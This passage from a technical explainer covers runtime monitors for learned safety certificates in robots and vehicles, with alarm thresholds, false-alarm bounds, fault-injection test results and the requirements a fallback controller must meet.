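where the monitor chooses the stake $\lambda\ge0$ before it sees the change and keeps it small enough that the score can't become negative. If the barrier is valid, the expected score never rises, so the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. An alarm at a score of 10 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 10% per run. If each step raises the score by 10%, the alarm takes 25 steps.

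Cao and colleagues tested this on a robot arm with injected faults, such as rotated commands and sideways pushes. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs without intervention, and in 19 when alarms could stop it and lock its joints. Many of the missed cases left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. To get earlier alarms, the researchers used a lower threshold at the start of each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. None of the fault-free runs caused an alarm.

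An alarm from this monitor is evidence that the certificate is invalid, but it does not mean the system will fail. In another test, added noise made the barrier invalid and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of the runs, but none left the safe set.

Alarms for unfamiliar inputs, such as the disagreement check of Seo and colleagues, assess each proposed action, so they can go off before the vehicle moves. They miss errors that all the networks share.

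Logging the smallest possible slack reveals a conflict at the current update, when it may already be too late. The equation residual at each logged state shows where the certificate overestimates what control can achieve. An engineer should also log the change in the certificate and the change the model predicted. In the invented log, the model predicts no change under full braking, but the certificate falls by 0.19 m in the first half second. Every earlier hard stop would have shown the same kind of loss, so this comparison could have revealed the weak brakes long before the crash.

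### What the fallback must guarantee

An alarm helps only if a fallback controller can still prevent a violation. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) distinguishes three nested sets. In the *safe set*, the system has not yet broken a limit. In the smaller *recoverable set*, the fallback can bring the system back without breaking a limit. The *trigger set*, where the monitor raises no alarm, must lie inside the recoverable set. The paper describes confusing the safe and recoverable sets as a common error. The braking vehicle at 3 m and 4 m/s is still in the safe set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the recoverable set, so an alarm there is too late.

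The trigger must also allow for the delay before the alarm. With brakes that deliver 1.8 m/s², the vehicle needs 4.44 m to stop from 4 m/s. If the monitor takes 25 updates of 0.1 s to raise an alarm, the vehicle travels another 10 m before it starts braking, so the evidence must start accumulating at least 14.4 m from the wall. Such a monitor suits slow deterioration over a long run, but a sudden fault close to an obstacle needs a filter that already includes a margin for it.

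The fallback needs separate evidence that it works from the whole recoverable set, with the real actuators and the worst expected disturbance. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* also requires it to have more control authority than the controller it replaces. The braking vehicle can use the same brakes for both controllers if the fallback takes over early enough. But a fallback that relies on the same faulty camera or learned certificate may fail along with the main controller.

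*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches to a fallback controller when the main controller's actions may be unsafe, and switches back when the system is safe and stable again. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses several fallback controllers, because one may be able to recover from a state where another can't. In three runs of one test, the vehicle stayed within 1 m of its path, and no intervention lasted longer than about one second.

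The fallback must also end in a state the system can maintain. Locking the joints works for a robot arm inside its workspace, but cutting a quadrotor's motors makes it fall.
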